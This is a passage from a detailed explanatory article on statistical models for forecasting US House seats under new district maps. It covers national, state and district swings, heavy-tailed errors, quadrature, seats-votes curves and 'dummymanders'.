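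Four points of margin are two points of vote share, compared with the 5.7 points on either side that the decade-long model allows. This comparison makes the polls look more accurate than they are, because the two points cover only the change in opinion before the election. National polls can also be wrong on the day, and FiftyPlusOne adds a separate national error for that. Silver Bulletin's 2026 midterm model also separates the two, with one term for drift in the national mood, which shrinks to zero by Election Day, and another for systematic error that remains on the day itself.

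The shortage of elections limits these models too. FiftyPlusOne estimates its errors by running its forecast on past elections week by week, which yields about 100,000 errors for individual seats. But these come from only about ten elections, so the site uses a heavier-tailed distribution to account for having so few national errors.

Someone analyzing a map can use the result without building a polling model. They would center βₜ in Kenny and colleagues' equation on the expected swing from the baseline instead of on zero, give it a smaller standard deviation, and leave the rest of the equation unchanged.

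### Adding points or adding logits

A uniform shift can add the same number of points to every district's vote share or the same amount to its logit. The table compares a five-point shift with a 0.20 logit shift in districts with different baselines.

| Baseline | Add five points | Add 0.20 to the logit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 55.0% |
| 60% | 65% | 64.7% |
| 70% | 75% | 74.0% |
| 80% | 85% | 83.0% |
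| 90% | 95% | 91.7% |

The two methods barely differ in any district that could change hands, but they connect districts to the national vote differently. In a country where half the districts are tied and half are at 80%, all with equal turnout, adding 0.20 to every logit moves the tied districts by five points and the others by three, so the national vote moves by four. An analyst simulating a four-point national swing must therefore move the close districts by five. If the logit version is correct, adding four points everywhere would predict too few districts changing party.

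It is hard to tell from the published evidence whether the shift is closer to uniform in percentage points or in logits. The Ohio scatterplot fits a slope of 1 on the percentage scale, but few contested districts are extreme enough to distinguish the two scales. The stronger argument for logits is still practical, since they keep any district's forecast vote share from passing 100%.

### Whether districts really move together

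Scholars have argued for decades about how uniform swings are, and Wolf shows that they often meant different things by "uniform". Under strict uniform swing, every district moves by the same amount. In the generalized version, which Gelman and King use, districts have the same expected movement but scatter randomly around it. In a third group of models, each state or region has its own swing, and districts scatter around that. All three assume that one district's deviation from the common movement gives no information about its neighbor's.

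Recent midterms don't fit that assumption well. Silver Bulletin points out that 2018 was a strong Democratic year with pockets of Republican strength, including Florida. In 2022, Republicans did very well in New York and New Jersey but not in most other places. Regional clusters like these would be rare if district errors were independent.

Wolf used Moran's I to measure the clustering in presidential votes by county. This statistic is near zero when neighboring places move independently and closer to 1 when they move alike. It was 0.66 for the swing from 2008 to 2012 and 0.61 for the swing from 2012 to 2016. State differences explain part of this. Utah, for example, moved sharply toward Mitt Romney, who had close ties to the state, and moved back four years later. But after Wolf allowed for a separate effect in each state, the 2016 figure was still 0.38, which means neighboring counties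 moved alike even compared with the rest of their state.

The county figures probably overstate how much swings cluster among House districts. A district of 760,000 people often combines many counties with different swings, and House races have different candidates, which should add independent variation. The figures are still good evidence that the forces moving voters vary geographically, and that state lines capture only some of that variation.

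Demographics account for part of that geography. If Hispanic voters moved six points more toward Democrats than everyone else, the extra swing would be about five points in the new 28th District of Texas, where they are 87% of adult citizens, and about half a point in a district where they are 8%. Education and religion can produce similar patterns, so two suburbs in different states may swing together while a rural district between them does not.

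Forecasters deal with this in two ways, and some do it by predicting the uneven swing. The Argument's *Split Ticket 2026 Midterms Model* estimates a likely electorate for each district and uses monthly surveys to apply a separate swing to each demographic group. It then blends the result with polls of individual races and a statistical model. This method can detect a shift like the Hispanic one before anyone votes, but it depends on small survey samples and can be wrong if Hispanic voters in South Texas shift differently from those in New Jersey.

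Other models keep the expected swing nearly uniform and let it vary in the simulations. In one Silver Bulletin simulation, Democrats might do better than expected among Hispanics and worse among Catholics or in the Northeast. FiftyPlusOne groups House districts by age, income, education, urbanization and race, and draws a shared error for each group. These errors average zero, so they widen the range of results without changing which party is favored in a district. Split Ticket's simulations also include correlated demographic errors.

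Silver Bulletin also multiplies the national swing by a district's elasticity, which is its sensitivity to the national mood. New Hampshire has many voters who could support either party, while most Georgia voters are strongly Democratic or Republican, so the same national shift should move New Hampshire more. Silver Bulletin reports that the adjustment usually has a minor effect.

Uneven swings may harm estimates of a map's average result less than they first appear to. Gelman and King acknowledged in 1990 that their model ignored links between neighboring districts, and argued that this was unlikely to bias the results systematically. Wolf later found that standard models of seats and votes were more robust to such links than expected. This is because a party's expected number of seats is the sum of its chances of winning each district. Links between districts change which seats a party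 tends to win or lose together, and therefore the range around the expected number, but the expected number itself stays the same if the party's chances in each district do.

### What goes missing when the map covers one state

The model of Kenny and colleagues has a national swing and a district error but nothing in between, and this omission matters most in a forecast for one state. If Texas moves three points further than the country, the extra movement has to be included in the district errors of all 38 Texas districts. The fitted district error is large enough to include it, because state movements were part of the historical data. But the simulations draw each district's error separately, so the errors mostly cancel across the state and almost no shared movement remains. In a national total, a surprise in Texas may be offset by one in Ohio, but a forecast for Texas alone includes no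 other states that could offset it.

Suppose a mapmaker draws five seats, each with a baseline of 54% for the mapmaker's party, and the national swing turns out to be zero. The typical district error is 4.5 points and, for simplicity, normally distributed. The table shows what happens if part of that error is a swing shared by the whole state. The total uncertainty in each district is the same in every row.

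| Typical statewide swing | Expected seats lost | Chance of losing at least three of the five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 5% |
| 2 points | 0.9 | 9% |
| 3 points | 0.9 | 13% |

A model without a statewide term correctly predicts the average number of seats, but it puts the chance of a disastrous result at less than half of what it would be with a three-point state swing. Forecasts are especially prone to this error for maps with several targeted seats at about the same margin, like the one Republicans drew in Texas.

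Omitting the error that districts share statewide becomes more serious as the national forecast improves. Across 38 districts with independent errors of 4.5 points, the average error is only about 0.7 points. If two points of the typical error are shared statewide, the average error is about 2.1 points, three times as large. In a decade-long forecast, uncertainty about the national swing, at 2.9 points, hides most of this difference, and the total uncertainty rises only from 3.0 points to 3.6. It no longer hides the difference once polls have pinned down the national swing.

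The state adjustments in PlanScore's model, typically one or two points, capture lasting differences between states. They don't account for a shift that is specific to one state in one election and disappears by the next.

The two large forecasting models from 2026 do include a term for such one-time movements. FiftyPlusOne draws a separate error for each state in its House simulations, and Silver Bulletin added a statewide draw this year that applies to every House, Senate and governor's race in a state. The same change would be easy to make in the redistricting model:

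logit of the district's vote share = baseline + national swing + state swing + district error

A forecaster could estimate the typical size of a state swing from the House results that Kenny and colleagues already use. This should be easier than estimating the typical size of a national swing, even though many states have few districts, because each election has dozens of state swings but only one national swing.

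## Modelling what is peculiar to each district

Even with perfect estimates of the national and state swings, forecasts for some districts would be far off. Minnesota's 7th District favored Donald Trump by about 30 points in both 2016 and 2020, yet Collin Peterson, a Democrat, held it from 1991 to 2021. Ebanks and colleagues credit Peterson's personal brand and his unusual mix of opposition to abortion, support for a border wall, and very progressive economics.

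Other departures happen only once. In 2006, Tom DeLay, the former Republican House majority leader, resigned his seat in Texas's 22nd District after an indictment, too late for his party to replace him on the ballot. The party had to rely on a write-in candidate, and a Democrat won the overwhelmingly Republican district by more than eight points. Rasmussen Reports' *Lessons from History* describes a similar upset in New Orleans, where Joseph Cao, a Republican, beat a scandal-plagued incumbent in a deeply Democratic district in December 2008 and lost badly two years later.

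Statisticians call a lasting difference like the one in Minnesota a district effect. The Texas result was a one-off surprise. Both are part of the district error in a single election, but they have different consequences over a decade. Suppose that, ignoring the national swing, a party has a 70% chance of winning a new seat in each of the decade's five elections. Its expected number of wins is 3.5, whatever the source of the uncertainty. If all the uncertainty comes from one-off surprises, its chance of winning all five is 0.7⁵, or 17%. If it all comes from a district effect that has not yet been measured, the chance is 70%, because the party will win either all five or none.

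### What nobody knows about a new district

An analyst can estimate the district effect for an existing district from several elections. Ellis Insight, an election-analysis site, gives California's 13th District, under the lines first used in 2022, a partisan lean of 54.0% Democratic to 44.2% Republican. Yet the Republican John Duarte won it in 2022 and barely lost in 2024. Democrats therefore fell about five points or more short of their baseline both times. The two shortfalls suggest a lasting effect, but Republicans also won more House votes nationally in both years, which probably explains part of the gap.

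Nobody can foresee a one-time event like DeLay's resignation in any district. In a new district, the lasting effect is also unknown, because there are no past elections from which to estimate it. The analyst knows only how large lasting effects usually are, but can draw one at random and keep it the same in every election of the decade.

New districts where a popular member is running are a partial exception. Vicente Gonzalez, a Democrat, won Texas's 34th District in 2024 even though Trump carried it. If a personal vote contributed to that result, it should persist among the voters who stayed in the district when Texas redrew it.

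The distinction also shows a mismatch in the model of Kenny and colleagues. They measured district errors around each district's usual House vote, which already includes the district's lasting effect, but their forecasts start from presidential votes, which don't. A Democrat like Peterson would beat a baseline of about 35% by more than 15 points in election after election, and the model would count each win as a new random error. The mismatch probably matters little now that House and presidential votes are so similar. PlanScore avoids it because its regression measures errors around a prediction from the presidential vote.

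### The parts of the model

Ebanks and colleagues wanted to replace the standard model, which is the regression behind JudgeIt, run separately for each election. It works on the percentage scale, and its errors are normally distributed and independent across districts. It can include a district effect, but analysts usually drop that when forecasting.

The new model works on the logit scale and has more parts:

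logit(vᵢₜ) = Xᵢₜβₜ + γᵢ + ηₜ + ωᵢₜ

Here vᵢₜ is the Democratic share in district i in election t, and Xᵢₜ contains the known facts about the district. The coefficients on those facts are βₜ, a symbol that has a different meaning in Kenny and colleagues' formula. γᵢ is the district effect, ηₜ is the national swing, and ωᵢₜ is the one-off surprise.

The surprises follow a t distribution, which is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are more common than under a normal distribution with the same standard deviation. Very small errors are more common too, so a prediction can be more informative in an ordinary district while still allowing for a very large error in an unusual one. The table compares the two distributions for a standard deviation of five points. The t distribution has four degrees of freedom, between the 2.9 of Kenny and colleagues and the maximum of about six that Ebanks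 and colleagues found.

| Size of the error | Normal distribution | t distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2.5 points | 38% | 48% |
| More than 10 points | 1 in 22 | 1 in 21 |
| More than 15 points | 1 in 370 | 1 in 76 |
| More than 20 points | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 210 |

With normal errors, the prediction would be off by more than 20 points in one of the 435 House districts about once in 36 elections, compared with about two districts in every election with t-distributed errors.

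The usual size of the errors has changed over time. When the model predicted an even split, about 60% of likely results were within five points of 50% in the 1950s and 2010s, but only about 40% were from the 1970s to the 1990s. Pooling all these elections could therefore make today's districts look too unpredictable. Kenny and colleagues pool the elections since 1976 but seem to avoid this problem. In their estimates, about 65% of results fall within five points of the prediction, or 58% after adding the national swing, which is closer to the pattern of the 2010s than to that of the 1970s to 1990s.

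The district effect, γᵢ, is the same in every election under one map. The model also uses the last House vote, so after one Peterson victory, the next prediction starts from that result, and γᵢ has to cover only what the last vote misses. This is why its typical size can be just 0.036, or 0.9 points, which would otherwise seem far too small for a case like Peterson's.

But the last vote also carries one-off surprises forward. Its coefficient is usually between 0.6 and 0.8. If a scandal adds ten points to a party's vote and the coefficient is 0.7, about seven of those points remain in the prediction for the next election, although the scandal may be over. After Cao, a Republican, won in New Orleans, this would have made his chances in 2010 look better than they were.

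On the logit scale, the national swing gives any two districts a covariance equal to the variance of ηₜ. Ebanks and colleagues give the example of 1994, when the Republicans' national campaign, the Contract with America, seemed to move all districts toward the party by about the same amount.

The last change links the coefficients across elections. In the standard model, the value of incumbency in 2016 provides no information about its value in 2018. The new model assumes that each coefficient varies around an average for all elections held under the same set of maps, and estimates from the data how much it varies. If it didn't vary at all, incumbency would be worth the same every year. The standard model is equivalent to putting no limit on the variation, so that each year is estimated separately.

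Linking the coefficients gives a forecaster a plausible range for the next election's coefficients, which nobody can measure in advance. It also adds a second source of error shared across districts. If the last vote predicts the next one less well than usual, for example, predictions will be wrong in many districts at once.

The *Supplementary Appendix* to Ebanks, Katz and King (2023) describes several alternatives that did worse. Normal errors on the logit scale produced too few results close to the prediction and too few big surprises. Ebanks, Katz and King also tried regional effects and found little predictable variation apart from the difference between the South and the rest of the country. This is evidence against other lasting regional differences, but it doesn't rule out swings that last one year, such as the Republican gains in New York in 2022. Their model has no term for a state's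 swing in a single election, so for one state's map it would have the same weakness as the model of Kenny and colleagues.

### How the models did on past elections

Ebanks and colleagues used 14,710 House contests from 1954 to 2020 and forecast 10,778 of them without using data from the same election. They first looked for extreme surprises. For each forecast contest, each model gave a range that should contain the result 99.99% of the time, so about one of the 10,778 results should have fallen outside a given model's range.

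Sixty-one results fell outside the standard model's ranges, including 12 in 1958, while only one fell outside the new model's. The cluster in 1958 suggests that thin tails were not the standard model's only problem. That election was a Democratic landslide, and a large shared swing would have pushed many districts away from their predictions at the same time.

In the test on the median House seat, one or two misses in 27 elections would have been normal, but the standard model had 20 and the new model had none.

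*How American Politics Ensures Electoral Accountability in Congress* (2024), which replaced the 2023 paper, reports slightly different results.

| | Standard model, 2023 | New model, 2023 | Standard model, 2024 | New model, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results outside the 99.99% range | 61 | 1 | 58 | 0 |
| Most in a single year | 12 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Misses for the median seat, out of 27 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

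In the 2023 comparison, both models used the same facts about each district. The 2024 version of the new model also uses members' retirements and the penalty that the president's party usually suffers in midterms, which the standard model leaves out. Some of the new model's advantage in 2024 could therefore come from this extra information. This doesn't affect the main conclusion, since the 2023 results were nearly identical. King, Ebanks and Katz (2024) repeated the result for the median seat in slides for a talk that October.

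In the 2024 paper, the standard model's errors were 3.3 points larger than the new model's in districts predicted to be nearly tied, enough to pick the wrong winner in a close race. The standard model was also poor at identifying competitive districts, defined as those where the Democrat gets between 45% and 55% of the vote. When it gave districts a 45%, 55% or 65% chance of being competitive, fewer than 35% of them were. The new model's probabilities were close to the actual frequencies.

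The new model's 95% intervals for the median seat contained the result in all 27 elections, but this is limited evidence. Correct intervals would contain all 27 results about a quarter of the time, and intervals that are too wide would do so more often. The test can therefore show that the standard intervals are too narrow, but not that the new ones are the right width. The evidence for single districts is better, because the new model's 95% intervals contained 95.1% of the results. Intervals built directly from the errors of earlier years, without assuming any particular distribution, did about equally well.

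There is another sign that the new model may be too cautious. The 2024 paper estimates that House members had an average risk of 10.9% of losing the next election, including defeats in primaries, but only about 6% of members who seek reelection lose. The 10.9% also covers members who retired, some because they expected to lose, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

### Why shared errors matter more than heavy tails

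The new model differs from the standard one in several ways, so Ebanks and colleagues also tested versions with only some of the changes. The table shows how often each version's 95% interval contained the median seat's vote.

| Version of the model | Elections in which the interval contained the result |
|---|---|
| Standard model | 25% |
| Heavy tails and the logit scale only | 40% |
| National swing and linked coefficients, with normal errors | 64% |
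| Full model | 100% |

Letting districts move together helped much more than adding heavy tails. According to the appendix, the standard model would never have predicted that the party in control of the House could lose it. With heavy tails but no shared errors, the model sometimes allowed for a change of control, but not often enough.

Suppose a party has an even baseline in 40 districts, and each district has an independent, normally distributed error of about 4.5 points. The party would win between 14 and 26 districts in about 95% of elections. Giving the errors heavy tails leaves this range unchanged, because the party still has an even chance in each district and the margin of a loss doesn't affect the seat count. But adding a shared swing with a typical size of three points widens the range to about 3 to 37 seats, because it can push all 40 districts the same way. For the same reason,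 the new model's intervals are about five times as wide as the standard ones for the median seat but only 1.4 times as wide for a single district.

Heavy tails mostly affect safe seats. With the five-point errors from the earlier table, a party with a baseline of 65% would lose about one seat in 740 under the normal distribution and one in 150 under the t distribution. Across 200 such seats, the t distribution would produce about one more upset per election. Some upsets would hurt Democrats and others Republicans, so the effect on the national total would be smaller.

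It is less clear why the version with shared errors and normal tails still failed in about a third of elections, because independent errors should nearly average out across 435 districts whatever their distribution. One possible explanation is that a few very large surprises distort a normal model's estimates of everything else, including the coefficients and the size of the national swing.

### The first election under a new map

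The tests leave out the first election of each redistricting decade, such as those of 1992, 2002 and 2012, because the model needs each district's previous House vote and a new district doesn't have one. The tests therefore establish the intervals' accuracy only for districts that had already held a House election, which no district in a proposed map has done.

Ebanks and colleagues discuss applying their model to a new map but don't test this. An analyst could take precinct results from the last House election, subtract the estimated effects of incumbency and of running unopposed, and add up what remains within each new district. If the next candidates are known, the analyst would then add the incumbency effect back. The other option is to use presidential results or an average of statewide races. That measure would have to be in the model from the start, or the analyst would need a second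 model to estimate the missing House vote from it.

Each method adds error to the prediction. If the estimated previous vote is typically off by four points and its coefficient is 0.7, the added error is about 2.8 points. Combined with an independent district error of 4.5 points, the total is about 5.3, an increase of less than a fifth. That is tolerable for one district, but these added errors may be correlated across districts. If every estimate in South Texas relies on an unusually Republican year, all of them will be wrong in the same direction, and the forecast range of seats will be too narrow, for the same reason as in the standard model.

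The published size of the district effect, 0.9 points, is also misleading when the previous House vote is unavailable, because it describes what remains after the model has used that vote. With a presidential baseline, the district effect has to cover every lasting gap between a district's House and presidential votes, so the analyst should re-estimate its size.

A mid-decade change like that of 2026 is easier to handle than redistricting after a census. Most states kept their maps in 2026, so an analyst could still estimate the coefficients from those states' 2022 and 2024 elections. After a census, nearly every state draws new districts, and the analyst has to use coefficients from the previous decade.

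An analyst could test forecasts for new maps on the elections that Ebanks and colleagues left out, those of 1992, 2002, 2012 and 2022. The analyst would add up earlier presidential votes within each new district, forecast the House vote without using that year's results, and count how many results fell inside the forecast intervals. Four elections are too few to show much about the size of the national swing, but they would provide well over a thousand district results for measuring the errors peculiar to each district.

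## From vote shares to a range of seats

To turn a district's expected vote into a chance of winning, an analyst compares the expected lead with the size of the errors that could erase it. In the model of Kenny and colleagues, the typical district error is 0.18 on the logit scale and the typical shared swing is 0.117. For a given swing, the calculation is:

chance of winning = F((baseline + swing) ÷ 0.18)

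The baseline and the swing are both in logits, and higher values favor the party. F(x) is the probability that a random draw from the model's t distribution is less than x.

In Georgia's 12th District, the Republican baseline of 56.1% has a logit of 0.245. With no swing, this lead is 1.36 times the typical error of 0.18, which gives the party an 87% chance of winning the seat. A five-point shift toward the Democrats reduces the lead to 0.045, a quarter of the typical error, and the chance to 59%.

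The overall 83% chance is an average of these chances across all the swings that might occur. It is lower than the 87% for a neutral year because a bad year lowers a leading party's chance more than a good year raises it. A typical swing of 2.9 points raises the Republican chance to 93% if it favors the party and lowers it to 74% if it doesn't.

### Averaging over swings without simulation

Drawing random swings is the obvious way to calculate this average, but it adds some random error. With 300 draws, an estimate of 83% would typically be off by about two points. Kenny and colleagues needed averages for every state's enacted map and for 5,000 computer-drawn alternatives per state, so using many more draws would have taken a lot of computing.

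They used Gauss-Hermite quadrature instead. This method replaces the random swings with a few carefully chosen ones and gives each a fixed weight, so that the weighted average is almost exact when the swing is normally distributed. Kenny and colleagues found six swings more than sufficient. For Georgia's 12th, the calculation looks like this:

| Shared swing | Weight | Republican chance |
|---|---|---|
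| 0.39 toward Democrats (9.7 points) | 0.26% | 24.2% |
| 0.22 toward Democrats (5.5 points) | 8.86% | 54.9% |
| 0.07 toward Democrats (1.8 points) | 40.88% | 79.5% |
| 0.07 toward Republicans (1.8 points) | 40.88% | 91.0% |
| 0.22 toward Republicans (5.5 points) | 8.86% | 95.8% |
| 0.39 toward Republicans (9.7 points) | 0.26% | 97.9% |

Multiplying each chance by its weight and adding the results gives 83.4%.

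Quadrature gives the average number of seats but not the range around it, which requires the probability of every possible seat total. In this model the districts are independent once the swing is fixed, so the analyst can calculate those probabilities exactly for each swing and then average them over many swings. Simulating whole elections gives the same answer with a little random error.

### Expected seats

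A party's expected number of seats is the sum of its chances of winning each district. If its chances in three districts are 90%, 60% and 20%, its expected number of seats is 1.7.

A district with a 50.01% Democratic baseline therefore adds about half a seat to each party's expected total. If its baseline fell to 49.99%, the expected number of Democratic seats would drop by less than 0.002, while a simple count of the districts Democrats carry would drop by one.

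Expected seat totals can look more precise than they are. *Gerrymandering and geographic polarization have reduced electoral competition* estimates an expected 208.1 Democratic seats under the maps that followed the 2020 census when the baseline is centered on a tied national vote, and 221.7 when it is centered on a Democratic share of 51.5%.

### Two maps for the same voters

Suppose a state has ten districts with equal turnout, and its voters are evenly split between the parties. Republicans are choosing between two maps. The thin map has eight districts that are 55% Republican and two that are 30% Republican. The thick map has six that are 60% Republican and four that are 35% Republican. The table uses a district error of 0.18 and a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is close to the published estimate of 2.9 degrees.

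| | Thin map | Thick map |
|---|---|---|
| Republican chance in each leaning district, no swing | 82.7% | 94.5% |
| Republican chance in each Democratic district, no swing | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| Expected Republican seats, no swing | 6.6 | 5.8 |
| Republican chance in each leaning district after a six-point Democratic swing | 42.1% | 78.7% |
| Expected Republican seats after the swing | 3.4 | 4.8 |

The six-point swing lowers the logit of the Republican vote share by 0.24 in every district. The Republican statewide vote falls to about 44% under either map, but the party loses more than three seats on the thin map and only one on the thick map. The thin map's eight districts fall from 55% Republican to 49%, while the thick map's six fall from 60% to about 54%.

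Counting carried districts exaggerates the change in seats. On the thin map, the count would fall from eight Republican seats before the swing to none after it. But results in individual districts will differ from the forecast, so Republicans should lose one or two of the eight even in a neutral year. After the swing, they should still win three or four, because they trail by only one point in each.

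The thin map gives Republicans more seats than the thick map if they win at least about 47.5% of the statewide vote, and fewer if they win less than that.

### How a gerrymander becomes a dummymander

Grofman and Brunell (2005), in *The Art of the Dummymander*, gave the name "dummymander" to a gerrymander by one party that benefits the other over the course of a decade and looks as if the other party had designed it. They compare a party's voting strength to a lifeboat, which can float in calm weather with too many people aboard and then sink in a storm.

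Their main example is the congressional map that Georgia's Democrats drew after the 1990 census. Democrats held the governorship and both houses of the legislature. The map had three Black-majority districts, which Bill Clinton carried by more than 40 points in 1992, and eight others that George H. W. Bush carried by between 5 and 26 points. Democrats won seven of the 11 seats in 1992 but only three in 1994, and they still had three in 2000.

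The mapmakers had reasons besides greed. The US Justice Department had insisted on the third Black-majority district, and six Democratic incumbents wanted seats they could win. Grofman and Brunell argue that the Democrats should still have conceded four districts and packed them with Republicans. They think Democrats could then have held all seven of the other districts, or at least six, for the whole decade.

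One bad election would not make the thin map a dummymander. Averaged over all swings, with a typical size of 0.117, Republicans win 6.4 seats on the thin map and 5.7 on the thick map. But if the state moved about two and a half points toward the Democrats and stayed there, Republicans would win fewer seats on average with the thin map than with the thick one. In Georgia, the long decline in Democratic support among white Southerners was a lasting shift of this kind, and Grofman and Brunell think the mapmakers should have anticipated it.

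For the same reason, we can't yet tell from the November 2026 elections whether any of the new maps are dummymanders. *Quantifying Gerrymandering in Ohio* concludes that Ohio's map was apparently meant to elect ten Republicans and five Democrats, but it elected seven Republicans and eight Democrats. Rakich (2026), in *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?*, found that the year's Republican gerrymanders had not backfired overall, though North Carolina's might have.

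### Where the spread comes from

On the thin map, the range around the 6.4 expected seats depends mostly on how much of the uncertainty the districts share. Over all futures, Republicans have a 79% chance of winning each of the eight leaning districts. Each seat is either won or lost, so its variance is the chance of winning times the chance of losing, or 0.79 × 0.21 = 0.166. If the districts were independent, the variance of the total would be the sum of these variances, about 1.3, and the standard deviation would be its square root, about 1.2 seats.

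A shared swing adds a term to the variance of the seat count for every pair of districts. If two of the eight districts were independent, Republicans would win both 62.6% of the time. With a typical shared swing of 0.117, they win both 64.4% of the time. The difference is only 0.018, but eight districts form 28 pairs and each pair counts twice in the variance, so the pairs add about 1.0. This raises the total variance to about 2.4 and the standard deviation to 1.5 seats.

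| Uncertainty in the thin map | Standard deviation | Chance Republicans win at most four of the eight | Chance they win all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same chance in each district, but all independent | 1.2 seats | 6% | 15% |
| Shared swing of 0.117 | 1.5 seats | 13% | 25% |
| Shared swing of 0.2 | 2.1 seats | 22% | 29% |

Treating the districts as independent would roughly halve the apparent risk of a very bad result and make winning every seat look less likely than it is.

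Kenny and colleagues made two forecasts for 255 House districts that voted in 2018. One averaged over all possible swings, and the other used the actual swing. The first had a visibly wider range, as it should. The number of seats Democrats won was well inside the expected range, although the test was somewhat easy because the 2018 results had helped determine the sizes of the swing and the errors.

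### Which assumptions matter most

The next table shows how the forecast for the thin map changes when one assumption is changed at a time. The starting case has a shared swing of 0.117 and a district error of 0.18.

| Assumption | Expected Republican seats | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 6.4 | 1.5 |
| Shared swing of 0.2 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| Baseline three points more Democratic | 5.1 | 1.9 |
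| Baseline three points more Republican | 7.2 | 1.1 |
| Additional three-point swing shared by the state | 6.1 | 1.9 |
| Same chances as the starting case, but independent districts | 6.4 | 1.2 |
| District error of 0.12 | 6.8 | 1.5 |
| District error of 0.24 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| Normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.20 | 6.5 | 1.6 |

The shared swing has the largest effect on the spread, raising the standard deviation from 1.2 seats with no sharing to 2.1 seats at 0.2, the highest value here. The baseline has nearly as large an effect on the spread and by far the largest effect on the average. Moving it three points toward the Democrats brings the eight districts close to 50%, where a swing in either direction changes the most seats, while moving it the other way makes them safer. A three-point error is plausible, since the choice between the 2020 and 2024 presidential votes moved some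 Texas districts by more than that. A statewide swing, which many models leave out, has the third-largest effect on the spread.

Doubling the district error from 0.12 to 0.24 lowers the expected number of Republican seats by 0.8 but barely changes the standard deviation of the seat total. Larger errors widen the range by making each seat less certain, but they also narrow it by making each result depend less on the shared swing. Here the two effects nearly cancel. Heavy tails affect the spread even less, because a district at 55% can change hands without an extreme error.

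This ranking applies to maps with many seats at similar, narrow margins. On the thick map, the two assumptions give similar standard deviations, about 0.8 seats with the shared swing and 0.7 with independent districts. The choice of statistical model therefore matters most for the riskiest maps.

### Seats-votes curves

A seats-votes curve comes from the same calculation with the swing held fixed. For each swing, the analyst adds up the party's chances of winning each district to get its expected number of seats, then plots that number against the party's overall vote share. A decade-long forecast averages over the curve, giving the most weight to the most likely swings.

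| Republican statewide vote | Expected seats, thin map | Expected seats, thick map |
|---|---|---|
| 44% | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| 47% | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| 50% | 6.6 | 5.8 |
| 53% | 7.3 | 6.0 |
| 56% | 7.7 | 6.1 |

The slope of the curve is the map's responsiveness, the change in a party's share of seats for each point of the vote. At an even split, another point of the vote gains Republicans 0.34 seats on the thin map and 0.09 on the thick one. With ten seats, the responsiveness is 3.4 and 0.9. The thin map is even more responsive when Republicans have between 44% and 47% of the vote, because its eight leaning districts are then close to tied. Its curve is also lopsided, since Republicans gain only about one seat if they rise six points from an even split but lose more than three if they fall six.

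McCartan and colleagues found that most congressional maps had a responsiveness between 0.5 and 3. The extremes were 0.04 in Wyoming, which has one safe Republican seat, and 7.9 in New Hampshire. In the model of Kenny and colleagues, each extra percentage point of the vote in a tied district raises a party's chance of winning it by about eight points. New Hampshire's value is therefore about what we would expect for a state with only close districts.

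For the whole House under the 2022 maps, Kenny and colleagues estimate that Democrats would win about 210 seats with half the national vote and would need 51.1% of the vote to win half the seats. They estimate that each additional point of the vote would add 7.8 seats, a responsiveness of about 1.8. The computer-drawn maps averaged 9.2 seats per point because they had more close districts. At the state level, Duke University's *Ignoring the Will of the People* found that newly proposed maps in North Carolina were less responsive than maps struck down in 2021.

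Analysts can also draw the curve without any district error. In *Implementing partisan symmetry*, DeFord, Dhamankar and colleagues (2020) give an example with five districts in which a party wins 21%, 51%, 61%, 85% and 87% of the vote, an average of 61%. They shift every district's vote by the same number of points and note when each district passes 50%. The resulting curve is a staircase, with the party gaining its first seat when its average vote reaches 24% and the others at 26%, 50%, 60% and 90%. At 61% the party has four seats, but it loses one if its vote falls by slightly more than a point. With a district error of 0.18, the district at 51% counts as 0.58 of a seat, and the party's expected total is about 3.5.

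Missouri's voters put a test based on such a staircase into the state constitution in 2018, then partly undid the reform two years later. The test required officials to shift the vote in every district by one to five points in each direction and see how the seats changed. In the ten-seat state, it would make the thin map look very secure. Republicans would keep all eight districts after losing up to four points and be tied in them after losing five. Under the thick map, they would hold six seats at every shift. The test would not show that some of the eight districts would probably shift by more or less than the uniform amount.

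DeFord and colleagues defend the simple version as the one people use, and argue that adding random error would not fix the problems they find in fairness scores based on the curve. The reply to them, *The essential role of statistical inference in evaluating electoral systems*, argues for a curve that includes random error. Including it is better for forecasting, because the simple version treats a one-point lead as a certain win.

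The same reply objects to drawing a curve for one state's House districts because a state's delegation is not a legislature. That is a good reason not to judge the fairness of the whole House from one state's curve, but a forecaster can still use the curve to estimate how many Republicans the state will elect.

### The shortcut in map-drawing tools

People who draw maps on public sites need a seat estimate that updates as soon as they move a precinct. Redistricting Data Hub's *Partisan Fairness in Dave's Redistricting App* (2024) explains that the site reports a "likely" number of seats, which is the sum of a party's predicted probabilities of winning each district and is often a fraction. The site's competitiveness score also changes gradually with the vote, from perfectly competitive at 50% to not competitive at all below 40% or above 60%.

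Nagle and Ramsay (2020), in *On measuring two-party partisan bias in unbalanced states*, set out a rule of this kind. Ramsay works with Dave's Redistricting. The rule treats the error in each district as normally distributed with a standard deviation of four points, and has no separate shared swing. A party with 55% of the vote is 1.25 standard deviations ahead, so its opponent gets 0.105 of a seat. (The paper calls 0.04 the variance, but this example works only if it is the standard deviation.)

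Nagle and Ramsay use Colorado's 2011 map to argue for counting seats in fractions. Democrats led in three of the seven districts on the average of 12 statewide elections, so a simple count gives them three seats and Republicans four. But three of the seven districts changed sides depending on the election, which a count in whole seats can't show. Using fractions, Nagle and Ramsay calculated a responsiveness of 3.3, so a five-point swing would move about one seat.

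The next table compares their rule with the model of Kenny and colleagues, again using three degrees of freedom.

| Party's baseline | Four-point rule | Model with no swing | Model averaged over all swings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 69% | 66% | 63% |
| 55% | 89% | 83% | 79% |
| 60% | 99% | 95% | 93% |
| 70% | Over 99.9% | 99% | 99% |

The rule gives the favorite a higher chance at every level, partly because it leaves out the national swing and partly because normal errors make large upsets too rare. In Georgia's 12th, it would give Republicans a 94% chance instead of 83%. Nagle and Ramsay designed it to measure a map's partisan lean before anyone knows the candidates, not to predict individual races. For measuring lean, a smooth rule is much better than counting whole seats.

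PlanScore avoids the shortcut by running its full regression model on each uploaded map.

The four-point rule can mislead someone comparing maps with different margins. It gives Republicans 7.2 seats on the thin map and 6.0 on the thick one, an advantage of 1.2 seats for the riskier map. The fuller model, averaged over all swings, puts that advantage at only 0.7 seats.

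## Comparing a map with its alternatives

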